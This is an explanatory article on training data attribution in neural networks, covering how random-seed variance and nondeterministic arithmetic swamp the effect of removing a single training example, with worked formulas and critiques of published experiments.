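# Random-seed variance and the effect of removing one training example

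## What removing one training example means, and why repeated training runs differ

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect a machine-learning model's behaviour. Its basic question is how the model's output would differ if one example had been absent from the training set. Answers help engineers trace errors, find mislabelled data and decide which data to keep. The question is difficult to answer for deep neural networks because two training runs on exactly the same data produce different models, and the difference between them is often larger than the change caused by removing one example.

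Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat in an armchair as a dog, and someone suspects that a training image of a dog in the same armchair caused the error. The direct test is to delete that image, retrain the classifier and check how it labels the cat. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) considered how removing a training example would change a neural network's prediction. One of their tests involved a handwritten digit that a classifier had mislabeled.

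For a simple model, removing one training example changes a prediction by the same amount every time. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) uses the example of four chairs that weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. A least-squares line fitted to all four predicts that a 10 kg chair will be about 95 cm tall. Without the 3 kg chair, the prediction rises by about 5 cm, to 100 cm. Repeating the calculation gives the same result because only one least-squares line fits a given set of points.

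### What varies between two training runs

A neural network has no such closed solution. It has weights, often millions or billions of them, and a loss function L that measures how wrong its output is on one example. Training tries to lower the average loss over all N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)],

where θ stands for the weights. The usual method is minibatch stochastic gradient descent. It starts from random weights. At each step the program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the batch's average loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. A full pass through the dataset is an epoch, and training usually runs for many.

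Training involves several random choices, and a seed determines most of them. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers. It determines the initial weights, the order in which examples fall into batches, data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), and dropout (switching off random units of the network during training). Programmers can give each of these its own seed, and some experiments vary one seed while keeping the others fixed.

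Training runs with the same seed can still differ because computers round after every addition, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. In standard double precision, (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 equals 1, but 10¹⁷ + (−10¹⁷ + 1) equals 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding. Graphics processors split long sums over thousands of parallel lanes, and Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that different hardware combines the pieces in different orders. The same seed also produces different random draws on different platforms, because each platform has its own generator. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two more causes on a single machine: software that selects its algorithms by automatic tuning, and parallel operations that update a shared value in no fixed order.

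These tiny rounding differences still matter. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with every random choice held constant matched exactly on CPUs, but their weights diverged within 100 steps on GPUs. Engineers can remove this source of variation too, but doing so slows training. Donaghy and colleagues removed it for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, so an outsider can replay any training step bit for bit on different hardware.

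Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, 100 times for each source of randomness. Accuracy was about 90%. Its standard deviation across runs was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, 0.22 when only the graphics processor's arithmetic varied, and 0.26 when everything varied at once. Any one source produces nearly as much variation as all of them together, because training amplifies small differences in the weights into different final networks.

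These networks' overall scores varied by only a quarter of a percentage point, but pairs of them disagreed on the label of roughly one test image in ten. An attribution question concerns a single prediction, and single predictions are much less stable than the overall score.

### The effect of one example, for one seed and on average

Pick an output f to study, for instance the loss on the misread cat. Write f(D, s) for its value after training on dataset D with seed s, and D∖z for the dataset without example z. The leave-one-out effect is

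f(D∖z, s) − f(D, s).

When f is a loss, a positive value means that removal made the prediction worse, so the example was helping. A negative value means the example was doing harm. (Some authors subtract the other way round.)

K and Søgaard's definition keeps the same initial weights in both runs, but deleting an example can change every batch, because the same seed can shuffle the remaining N − 1 examples into a different order. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, avoided this by leaving the example in place and setting its weight in the loss to zero.

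Two further quantities average over seeds. Seed variance is the variance of f(D, s) across seeds with the data unchanged, so measuring it involves no removal at all. The expected leave-one-out effect is

E[f(D∖z, s)] − E[f(D, s)],

where E denotes the average over all the randomness of training. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, treat this as the more standard version for neural networks and trace it to K and Søgaard.

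The plain leave-one-out effect depends on the seed s, so it has one value per seed, each correct for its own pair of runs. The expected effect averages over seeds, so for a given example and output it has one value per dataset and training procedure.

The table shows how different the two can look, using invented losses on the misread cat from eight training runs, four with the suspect image and four without.

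| Seed | Loss with the image | Loss without it | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 2.31 | +0.39 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 2.05 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 1.98 | +0.27 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 1.94 | −0.23 |
| Mean | 2.05 | 2.07 | +0.02 |

An investigator who ran only seed 2 would conclude that the suspect image was harmful, since the loss falls without it, but one who ran only seed 1 would conclude that it was helping. The average effect over four seeds is +0.02, but the individual effects have a standard deviation of about 0.36, so the average has a standard error of 0.18 and even the sign of the average effect is uncertain. Reducing the standard error to 0.01, half the apparent effect, would take about 1,300 pairs of runs.

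The spread in the last column comes mostly from seed variance, and it enters twice, once for each run:

Var[effect] = Var[f(D∖z, s)] + Var[f(D, s)] − 2 Cov[f(D∖z, s), f(D, s)].

Using paired seeds, so that both runs share initial weights and data order, reduces the variance of the measured effect only to the extent that the runs stay correlated. If they become uncorrelated, the measured effect has about twice the seed variance of a single run. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect of an example as a random variable, and they found that its standard deviation often exceeds its typical size.

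The attribution target, also called the ground truth, is the quantity that an attribution method is supposed to predict. It could be either the per-seed effect or the expected effect. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) explains that the expected effect describes what a training procedure would do on average with other data, while someone with a deployed model may want to know what an example did to that particular model. In the cat case, the complaint is about one model, so the average over models nobody deployed may be irrelevant. But someone deciding whether to drop the image before the next training run has little use for an effect specific to an old seed.

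### Why the effect shrinks as the dataset grows

Each example has weight 1/N in the average loss, and removing an example sets its weight to zero. Koh and Liang's digit classifier had 55,000 training images, so each image carried less than 0.002% of the weight in the loss. The same holds with minibatches, because each example appears once per epoch and supplies one in N of the gradient terms, whatever the batch size. Other things equal, removing an example from a dataset ten times as large has about a tenth of the effect.

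Seed variance has no factor of 1/N. The initial weights come from the same distribution regardless of dataset size, and a larger dataset has more possible orders. More data may steady some predictions and so lower the seed variance somewhat, but not necessarily in proportion to 1/N. If the effect of removing one example shrinks as 1/N while the seed variance stays constant, the number of runs needed to detect the effect grows as N². With ten times the data, detecting it takes a hundred times as many runs, and each run takes longer.

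This argument is about typical examples, and it has exceptions in both directions. Koh and Liang describe the other training points as offering "resistance" to a removal. When few of them constrain the model in the relevant direction, as when the removed example is the only picture of its kind, the resistance is weak and the effect can be large even in a big dataset. Redundancy can make the effect small. K and Søgaard sketch a classifier whose boundary depends on two neighbouring points. Removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both moves the boundary completely. The model may therefore have learned something from an example even when its leave-one-out effect is near zero.

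### Influence functions

Measuring the effect of every example in a set of 50,000, with 100 seeds each, would take five million training runs. Most attribution methods try to predict the result without retraining, and the best known are influence functions, which Koh and Liang took from robust statistics. The idea is to change an example's weight very slightly and extrapolate. Give example z the weight (1 + ε)/N in the average loss, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the loss at ε = 0. At a minimum the gradient is zero. For it to remain zero as ε changes, the minimum has to move at the rate −(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂), where ∇ denotes a gradient with respect to the weights and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around θ̂. Removal corresponds to ε = −1, and the chain rule carries the shift in the weights over to the output:

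f(D∖z) − f(D) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The 1/N argument reappears as the factor in front. Published versions often drop it, since it does not alter the ranking of examples.

This formula does not contain the seed s. Its derivation assumes that the average loss has a unique minimum and that training has found it. If both conditions held, every seed would lead to the same weights, so seed variance would be zero and the per-seed and expected effects would be equal, as they are for the chairs. Neither condition holds for deep networks. Their loss surfaces have many low points, with directions that are flat or curve downwards, and training usually stops before it settles in any of them. In practice, researchers evaluate the formula at the weights from a single run, so the estimate depends on the seed.

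When H has no usable inverse, the standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to each diagonal entry of H or of an approximation to it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the variants. Damping makes the formula computable but does not restore the unique minimum, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that such repairs shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

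### Noise in retraining is noise in the grade

Researchers judge attribution methods by how well their predictions match the results of retraining. Koh and Liang took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on their misclassified digit, removed each in turn, and retrained. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. But their model was logistic regression, a convex problem of the kind the theory requires, where the seed has almost no effect on where training ends.

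For a deep network the retrained output contains seed noise, and the noise lowers the grade of every method, good or bad. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. They do so for removals of many examples at once, but the algebra is the same for one. Seed noise in the retraining is unrelated to the method's predictions, so it leaves the covariance between the two alone. It does inflate the variance of the retrained outputs, which sits in the denominator of the correlation. With R seeds per removal,

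measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R),

where λ is the noise-to-signal ratio: the variance that training randomness causes, divided by the variance that changing the data causes. Suppose λ is 100, which is easy to reach when the signal is a single example. A method that predicts every expected effect perfectly then scores 0.10 with one seed per removal, and it takes 100 seeds per removal to lift the score to 0.71. Testing more removals does not help, because the shortfall is a bias and does not average away. Only more seeds, or an explicit correction for the noise, will do it. The bill mounts quickly: *LoRIF* (2026) reports a check of just 50 removals on a small language model, averaged over 50 seeds, that took 2,550 training runs.

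Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. K and Søgaard found that leave-one-out scores from different seeds barely correlate, and they rejected the leave-one-out effect as a gold standard. Nguyen and colleagues would keep it for the minority of cases in which the effect is clearly larger than the noise. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the leave-one-out effect is a sound target that is measured with noise, so a low correlation does not necessarily count against a method. The attenuation formula supports that last point, but when a perfect method would score 0.10, a score of 0.10 or below is also little evidence that a method works.

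## Small image classifiers retrained with and without each example

Retraining without each example in turn is practical only when the dataset and the network are both very small, so the first systematic measurements come from toy image classifiers. K and Søgaard trained a simple convolutional network (CNN), which scans an image with small learned filters, on two tasks. The first was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with 1,000 training images from the digit collection MNIST. The second was to tell the letter A from B, with about 800 images from CoMNIST, a similar collection of letters. The network was 95% to 100% accurate.

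The study measured the leave-one-out effect of every training image on each of 200 test images, using four seeds, and compared the effects under one seed with those under another. One experiment varied only the initial weights, another only the data order, and a third only the batch size. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of effects, and the share of the top tenth of training images under one seed that is also in the top tenth under the other. This share would be 10% for two random rankings.

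| What differed | MNIST: correlation | MNIST: shared top tenth | CoMNIST: correlation | CoMNIST: shared top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.043 | 18.8% | 0.008 | 11.6% |
| Data order | 0.112 | 16.6% | 0.004 | 10.3% |
| Batch size | 0.147 | 27.4% | 0.014 | 13.2% |

On CoMNIST, the ranking from one seed says almost nothing about the ranking from another. On MNIST it says a little.

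K and Søgaard recommended averaging the effects over many models. They trained two groups of 20 models, each model with its own initial weights and data order, and measured the correlation between the group averages. On MNIST it was 0.595, compared with 0.238 for single models. On CoMNIST it rose only from 0.004 to 0.007, so it is unclear whether more seeds would reveal a signal. Even on MNIST, the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the effects, reached only 0.13. A few training images probably have large, repeatable effects, while the order of the rest is close to random.

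The 0.238 figure is odd compared with the table. It comes from pairs of models that differed in both initial weights and data order, yet these agreed better than pairs that differed in only one. Each table row for initial weights or data order is based on six pairs of models from four seeds, so the correlations are rough.

K and Søgaard also had a conceptual objection to using the leave-one-out effect as a gold standard. If the network first trains on an example at step k, removing that example changes the network's state at every later step, and so changes the effect of every later example. The final difference in loss therefore mixes the removed example's own contribution with changes in the other examples' contributions. This is a fair objection to reading the effect as one example's separate contribution. It matters little if the question is what would have happened without the example,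 since the answer should include those knock-on changes, but the instability is a problem on either reading.

### The effect as a random variable

Nguyen and colleagues argued that an average alone is not enough and that users need to know the variance too. They treat a trained network as a random draw from the networks that training could have produced. The leave-one-out effect, which they write as τ, is then the difference between two random losses. A pair of one training image and one test image counts as noisy when

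√Var(τ) > E|τ|,

that is, when the standard deviation of the effect exceeds its average absolute size. If the effects follow a bell curve across seeds, this happens whenever the mean effect is smaller than about 0.73 standard deviations.

Their MNIST subset had 150 training images of three digits and 900 test images, and their CIFAR-10 subset had 500 training and 500 test images. They measured the effect of each training image on each test image, which made 135,000 pairs on MNIST and 250,000 on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they trained ten networks without it and compared them with ten networks trained on the full subset. They saved a copy of each network, or checkpoint, after each of its last five epochs and counted every checkpoint as a sample, so each group of ten networks gave T = 50 samples. In one version the ten runs had different initial weights, and in another they had the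 same initial weights but different batch orders.

The main network had two convolutional layers and trained for 15 epochs on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10, in batches of 32. With 150 images, 15 epochs is only about 75 training steps.

For each pair, a t-test was run of the hypothesis that the mean effect is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one if the hypothesis is true, so a low value is evidence of a real effect. The p-values were then averaged over all pairs.

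| Network | Training images | What varied | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer CNN | 150 from MNIST | initial weights | 0.331 |
| Two-layer CNN | 150 from MNIST | batch order | 0.025 |
| Two-layer CNN | 500 from CIFAR-10 | initial weights | 0.692 |
| Two-layer CNN | 500 from CIFAR-10 | batch order | 0.487 |
| Vision transformer | 150 from MNIST | batch order | 0.786 |
| Vision transformer | 500 from CIFAR-10 | batch order | 0.777 |
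| Two-layer CNN | all 60,000 of MNIST | initial weights | 0.761 |

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The last row covers only 1,000 pairs, from 100 training images and 10 test images, because retraining on the full dataset takes much more computation. The 0.487 is uncertain because two other tables in the paper give 0.623 for what looks like the same experiment.

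Nguyen and colleagues took the high averages to mean that noise obscures the effect of most training images. They took the 0.025 figure to mean that almost every training image influences every test image consistently, regardless of batch order.

They ran the same test on estimates from attribution methods. Influence functions were about as unstable as retraining, with averages of 0.352 on MNIST and 0.575 on CIFAR-10 when the initial weights varied. Grad-Cos, which scores a training image by how closely its gradient aligns with the test image's, had averages of 0.003 and 0.356. They called this overconfident and warned against methods that are much steadier than retraining.

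### Initial weights, model size and dataset size

The paper's first explanation for the differences is that initial weights cause more noise than batch order. On MNIST, the average p-value fell from 0.331 to 0.025 when all runs started from the same weights. On CIFAR-10 the fall is smaller, and it nearly disappears if 0.623 is the right figure. However, K and Søgaard found that changing the data order made leave-one-out effects about as unstable as changing the initial weights did, and Summers and Dinneen found that the two sources caused nearly equal variation in accuracy in a larger network. Seventy-five training steps may be too few for a change in batch order to change the final network much.

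Nguyen and colleagues also concluded that larger models make the effects less reliable. Part of their evidence is that a three-layer CNN had an average p-value of 0.370 on MNIST, compared with 0.025 for a two-layer CNN. But one table lists the three-layer experiment under varying batch order, and two others list it under varying initial weights. If those two tables are right, the 0.370 should be compared with 0.331, the two-layer p-value under varying initial weights, and the third layer made almost no difference. The corresponding p-values on CIFAR-10 would be 0.692 for two layers and 0.687 for three.

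The vision transformer's p-value of 0.786 is far above the small CNN's 0.025 in the same condition, but the two models differ in more than size. The transformer started from pretrained weights, and the experimenters trained only small adapter layers inside it. These have about 600,000 weights, slightly fewer than the three-layer CNN. A pretrained network may depend very little on any one of 150 digits, so the p-value could have risen because the effect shrank, without any increase in noise.

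If effects shrink as 1/N, they should become harder to detect as the dataset grows. The p-values follow no such steady course:

| MNIST training images | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean p-value | 0.058 | 0.421 | 0.714 | 0.675 | 0.331 | 0.374 |

On CIFAR-10 the average p-value moves the other way at first, falling from 0.665 with 100 images to 0.543 with 300, then rises to 0.692 with 500. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that adding images first makes batches more varied, which adds noise, and that later each image matters so little that its effects are uniformly small and vary less. The second part of this explanation does not account for a lower p-value, because if the mean and the spread shrink in proportion, their ratio and the p-value stay the same. The full MNIST result, 0.761, fits the 1/N argument better.

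The ups and downs could also be due to chance. An average over 135,000 pairs is less precise than that number suggests, because all the pairs depend on the same few runs. The ten networks trained on everything appear in every pair, and each group of ten retrained networks is used for all 900 test images. Vary and colleagues note that noise is correlated across test queries because the same training run is used for all of them. If the ten full-data networks happen to do badly on one test image, the measured effects of all 150 training images on it shift together. A new set of ten seeds could change the average substantially, and the paper gives only one average for each dataset size.

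### Problems with the t-test

The t-statistic divides the mean effect by its standard error, an estimate of how far the mean could stray by chance. Apart from the sign, the published formula is

t = mean(τ) / √(Var(τ) / T²).

Var(τ) is the variance of the differences across all T² = 2,500 pairs made of one sample from each side. Dividing it by T² treats those differences as independent, which they are not, because they all come from the same 50 samples per side.

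If the runs on the two sides are unrelated and the test loss has seed variance σ², the differences have variance 2σ², so the formula gives a standard error of √(2σ²/2,500), or about 0.03σ. With 50 independent samples a side, the correct value is √(2σ²/50), or 0.2σ, which is seven times larger. But the 50 samples are not independent, because five checkpoints from consecutive epochs of one run are likely to be very similar. If the extra checkpoints add no information, there are effectively ten samples a side, and the correct standard error is 0.45σ, sixteen times the formula's value.

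A short calculation shows how much this matters. If t follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, the average two-sided p-value is

1 − (2/π) arctan(s).

When there is no effect, a correct test has s = 1 and an average p-value of 0.5, because its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average drops to 0.09 with s = 7 and to 0.04 with s = 16. Training images with no effect could therefore produce an average not far above the 0.025 on MNIST, so the MNIST average may reflect real effects but isn't enough to establish them.

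The averages well above 0.5 are stranger, because real effects and standard errors that are too small both lower p-values. An average of 0.692 corresponds to s = 0.53 and an average of 0.786 to s = 0.35, so the mean effects were typically much smaller than the supposed standard error.

Shared seeds could cause this. The runs with and without an image start from the same initial weights, so a seed that gives a high loss with the image probably gives a high loss without it too. This shared variation cancels in the mean effect but not in Var(τ), which also compares runs from different seeds. The test therefore compares the effect with noise that the effect does not contain. A paired test, which compares only runs with the same seed, would avoid the problem and might find effects that this test missed.

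Shared seeds are probably not the whole explanation. With ten effective samples on each side, an average p-value of 0.692 would require the losses with and without an image to correlate at about 0.999 across seeds, which is very close agreement for networks that trained separately for some 480 steps. The reported values may come from a calculation that differs from the printed formula, or from a one-sided test, in which an effect in the wrong direction gets a p-value near 1. Because the pairs share runs, chance could also move an average away from 0.5 even if the test were correct. In any case, an average of 0.786 is not evidence of more noise than an average of 0.5.

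### An undetected effect and a noisy effect

Nguyen and colleagues treat a higher p-value as a sign that noise is more dominant, but a p-value also depends on the number of runs, which has no bearing on how noisy an effect is. A pair whose mean effect is half its standard deviation counts as noisy by their criterion. With ten independent pairs of runs, t would be about 1.6, and the test would usually miss the effect. With 50, t would be about 3.5, and the test would usually find the effect, even though it is just as noisy. Their appendix shows this dependence on sample size, since the p-values improve as they count more checkpoints from the same runs.

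The high average p-values show, at most, that this test did not detect most of the effects. Whether the noise is larger than the effect depends on the ratio of the standard deviation to the effect's average absolute size. Nguyen and colleagues state that the standard deviation is often larger, but their tables give p-values instead of this ratio.

The correlations from K and Søgaard are better evidence here, because they compare effects across seeds directly and need no standard error. If each measured effect is a true effect plus independent seed noise, a correlation of r between two seeds means that the variance of the noise is 1/r − 1 times the variance of the true effects. Their MNIST correlations across seeds range from 0.043 to 0.238, so the noise in a single measurement has roughly 3 to 22 times the variance of the true effects. On CoMNIST the ratio is above 100, although correlations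 that small may really be zero.

A test of the mean can also miss changes in how much predictions vary across runs. In a small regression example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one point shifts the average prediction only modestly but sharply increases the spread.

### The pairs that stay stable

Nguyen and colleagues call a pair low-noise when its p-value is below 0.05. They found such pairs in most of their experiments with CNNs, and more of them when the initial weights were fixed and the dataset was small. They found practically none with the vision transformer. The low-noise pairs may be stable because the network memorises the training image.

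They advise evaluating attribution methods only on low-noise pairs, and not using attribution at all where no such pairs exist. In the example they show in detail, across all pairs, no method's average estimates correlated with the average effects of retraining. Agreement was better among low-noise pairs but still weak.

The principle is sound, because a method cannot score well against measured effects that are mostly noise, but the selection rule is weak. Of 135,000 pairs with no effect, a correct test would pass about 6,750 by chance. A test whose standard error is seven times too small would pass more than three quarters of the 135,000. Selection also exaggerates the effects that remain, because a pair is more likely to pass when noise pushes its measured effect away from zero. Choosing the pairs with one set of seeds and measuring their effects with another would avoid this exaggeration.

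Another problem is that finding low-noise pairs takes the same repeated retraining that attribution methods are meant to avoid. This makes sense for building a benchmark, but a user with one deployed model and one puzzling prediction seldom has the compute for it.

Averaging an attribution method's estimates over several trained networks takes less compute, and Nguyen and colleagues tried it for finding mislabeled images. They gave a random 10% of the training images wrong labels and ranked each image by its estimated influence on its own loss. The share of wrong labels near the top of the ranking varied widely between networks. They compared these rankings with one based on the average score over all 50 sampled networks, and concluded that wrong labels are harder to find reliably from a single network's scores.

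### How far the results extend

Apart from the check on full MNIST, these experiments used at most about 1,000 training images. The CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers. The two-layer CNN labelled 99% of its 500 training images correctly but only about 38% of the test images. Many of its test predictions were probably close enough for a new seed to change, so the noise may be larger than in a well-trained network. Nguyen and colleagues list the small datasets and simple tasks among the study's limitations.

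Two later papers describe similar experiments, but neither is a replication. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on a subset of MNIST, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. One of those images got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. But the scores came from attribution methods and were not checked against retraining, so the experiment shows only that the estimates are unstable.

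Panda and colleagues define an example's influence as how easily someone could tell, from a model's output, whether training had included the example. This definition helps separate detection from noise. When the outputs with and without the example follow bell curves of equal width, influence is the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation. Extra runs make the estimate of this ratio more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Measuring it directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without the example, so they estimate it from gradients collected during a single run. This takes less compute, but it replaces variation between seeds with variation between steps of one run, and the two may differ.

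*LoRIF* does report real retraining, on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights. The training set was 1,024 text sequences, and the experimenters removed 50 of them one at a time, with 50 seeds for each. The design avoids several of the problems above because each run without a sequence is paired with a run that includes it and has the same initial weights and data order. Removing the sequence makes one batch smaller and leaves the others unchanged. Averaged over the seeds, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.36 with one attribution method's estimates and 0.40 with another's. Such correlations would be very unlikely if the averaged effects were pure noise, so removing one sequence does have a repeatable effect in a model of this size, at least when the training set is small. *LoRIF* does not report how much the effects varied from seed to seed, so its results cannot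 show how often the noise exceeds the effect.

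## How tiny changes early in training grow into different networks

In most of the networks that researchers have tested, training amplifies small differences, so using the same seed for runs with and without an example does not isolate that example's contribution.

### What a new seed changes

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, the networks correctly labelled an average of 94.42% of the 10,000 test images. The standard deviation was 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst networks were 1.4 points apart.

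A gap of 1.4 points looks as if some seeds produce better networks. To check, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, and the single best network on the first half did no better than average on the second. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Most of the variation in test scores is luck with particular images. (Short training is different: after 4 epochs the corresponding figure is 0.52 points, so some of those networks really are better.)

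The networks are almost equally good, but they get different images wrong. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% labeled one test image correctly and 60.7% labeled another correctly. If errors on the two images were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Only five of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

With independent errors, the variance of accuracy on n test images is

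(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + ε_n(1 − ε_n)],

where ε_i is the share of runs that get image i wrong. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the measured 0.149. It also implies that any two of these networks differ on whether they get an image right for about 4.2% of the test set, or 420 images. About half of those changes go each way, so they nearly cancel in the overall score.

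This variation may be impossible to remove without making the networks more accurate. Jiang and colleagues showed that if a training procedure is calibrated, the rate at which two runs disagree equals the average error rate, and Jordan gives a short proof. Calibrated means that if 30% of runs label each image in a group "cat", then 30% of those images are cats. Image classifiers come close to meeting this condition, so two runs of a classifier with 5% error should disagree on about 5% of images.

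The random seed affects accuracy more on test images that differ from the training data. For classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, Jordan estimates that the true standard deviation of accuracy across seeds is 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

### Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount

All of these runs had different initial weights, batch orders and augmentations. Summers and Dinneen had found that any one source of randomness produces about as much variation as all of them together, so they looked for the smallest change that would produce that much variation. They changed one weight in the first layer of their 14-layer classifier to the next number that a 32-bit format can represent, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the arithmetic.

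After one epoch, the original and altered networks had similar test accuracies, with one at 25.56% and the other at 25.74%. The gap grew to 2.3 points after two epochs and to more than 10 after three, when one was at 30.85% and the other at 41.27%. Both were at about 90% by the end of training, but they were different networks. Over 100 runs, each with a different weight altered, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points, compared with 0.26 when every source of randomness varied.

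The table shows the percentage of test predictions on which two networks differ, both after a one-bit change and when everything varies.

| Network and data | One-bit change | Everything varies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| One hidden layer, fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 23.4 | 24.9 |
| One hidden layer, convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| 14-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
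| 18-layer network, ImageNet | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Recurrent language model, Penn Treebank | 17.7 | 17.4 |

In the linear model, which has a convex loss, the one-bit change never grows. In the deeper networks and the language model, it causes as much disagreement as a new seed does. The small convolutional networks are in between, and sharing a seed removes about half of their disagreement. Paired seeds should therefore reduce noise more in the leave-one-out experiments on MNIST than in larger networks.

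Jordan repeated the test by multiplying one initial weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, pairs of networks with the same seed disagreed on 5.14% of test images, and pairs with different seeds on 5.19%. In short training runs, changing the weight had less effect, producing 7.0% to 7.5% disagreement compared with about 8.5% for new seeds. Jordan also reports that changing only the first batch of data, or only the numerical precision of the first step, has a similar effect. The first-batch result is more relevant here because removing an example also changes a batch.

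Summers and Dinneen tried changing the learning rate, the number of epochs, the momentum and the optimizer, and capping the size of gradients, but none of this made training less sensitive. Wider networks did disagree less, but pairing seeds still wouldn't reduce their disagreement, because at eight times the normal width, two networks disagreed on 3.8% of images whether one bit differed or everything did.

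### How a small difference grows

At each step, training moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg(θ), where g is the gradient of the batch's average loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Suppose a second run sees the same batches but has weights θ + d, with d tiny. After one step the difference between the runs is

d(t+1) = d(t) − η[g(θ + d(t)) − g(θ)].

For small d, the two gradients differ by about H d(t). Here H is the Hessian again, this time for the current batch at the current weights. So

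d(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH) d(t),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves d unchanged. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh.

If the curvature h is between 0 and 2/η, the loss surface is a valley in that direction and both runs move towards its floor, so the difference between them shrinks. If h is negative, the surface is a ridge and the runs move apart, so the factor is greater than 1 and the difference grows. The difference also grows if h is above 2/η, because the valley is so narrow that each step overshoots the floor and lands higher on the other side. If h is 0, the surface is flat in that direction and the difference stays the same.

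If η = 0.1 and h = −0.5, each step multiplies a difference by 1.05, so a difference of 10⁻⁷ reaches size 1 after ln(10⁷)/ln(1.05), or about 330 steps. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the general rule that a difference of size δ reaches size 1 after about ln(1/δ)/Λ steps. Λ is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic growth per step, which is about 0.049 in this example.

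Removing a training example creates a larger initial difference. In a batch of 128, an example whose gradient has length 1 contributes 0.1/128, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴, to the movement of the weights. At the same growth rate, a difference of that size reaches 1 in about 147 steps. That is only about 180 steps sooner than a difference of 10⁻⁷, which starts almost 8,000 times smaller. An epoch of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 has 391 steps, so at this rate either difference would reach 1 in less than one epoch. Even if only 1% of the removal's effect pointed along the growing direction, the difference would take only 94 more steps to reach 1.

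In real training, unlike in this example, H changes at every step, and a direction that amplifies the difference at one step may shrink it at the next. The approximation also breaks down once the difference is large, which is a more serious problem for attribution. While the approximation holds, the final difference is proportional to the initial one, so a large effect can still accurately reflect what the example did, in magnified form. Once it fails, the two runs have different gradients and curvature, and the final difference no longer scales with the initial change. Some later methods depend on training setups smooth enough to keep the approximation valid.

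### How early and how large

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how a network's sensitivity to small weight changes varies during training. They trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, added a small perturbation to the weights of one copy, and trained both copies to the end. Both copies saw the same batches and augmentations and used deterministic arithmetic, so without the perturbation they stayed identical. The main experiments used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps.

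Each perturbation was either random noise in all directions or the gradient of an extra batch, rescaled to a chosen size, which imitates an additional training step. Sizes are relative to the network's initial weights, so a 1% perturbation is one hundredth as large as those weights taken together.

Distance between the final weights is a poor guide to whether two networks are really different, because a low-loss region can be very wide. Kwok and colleagues therefore also measured the loss barrier. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions α and recorded how far the training loss L rose above the level that the two ends would suggest:

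barrier = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)].

If the barrier is near zero, the straight line between the networks stays in one low-loss region, while a high barrier means the line crosses a region of higher loss.

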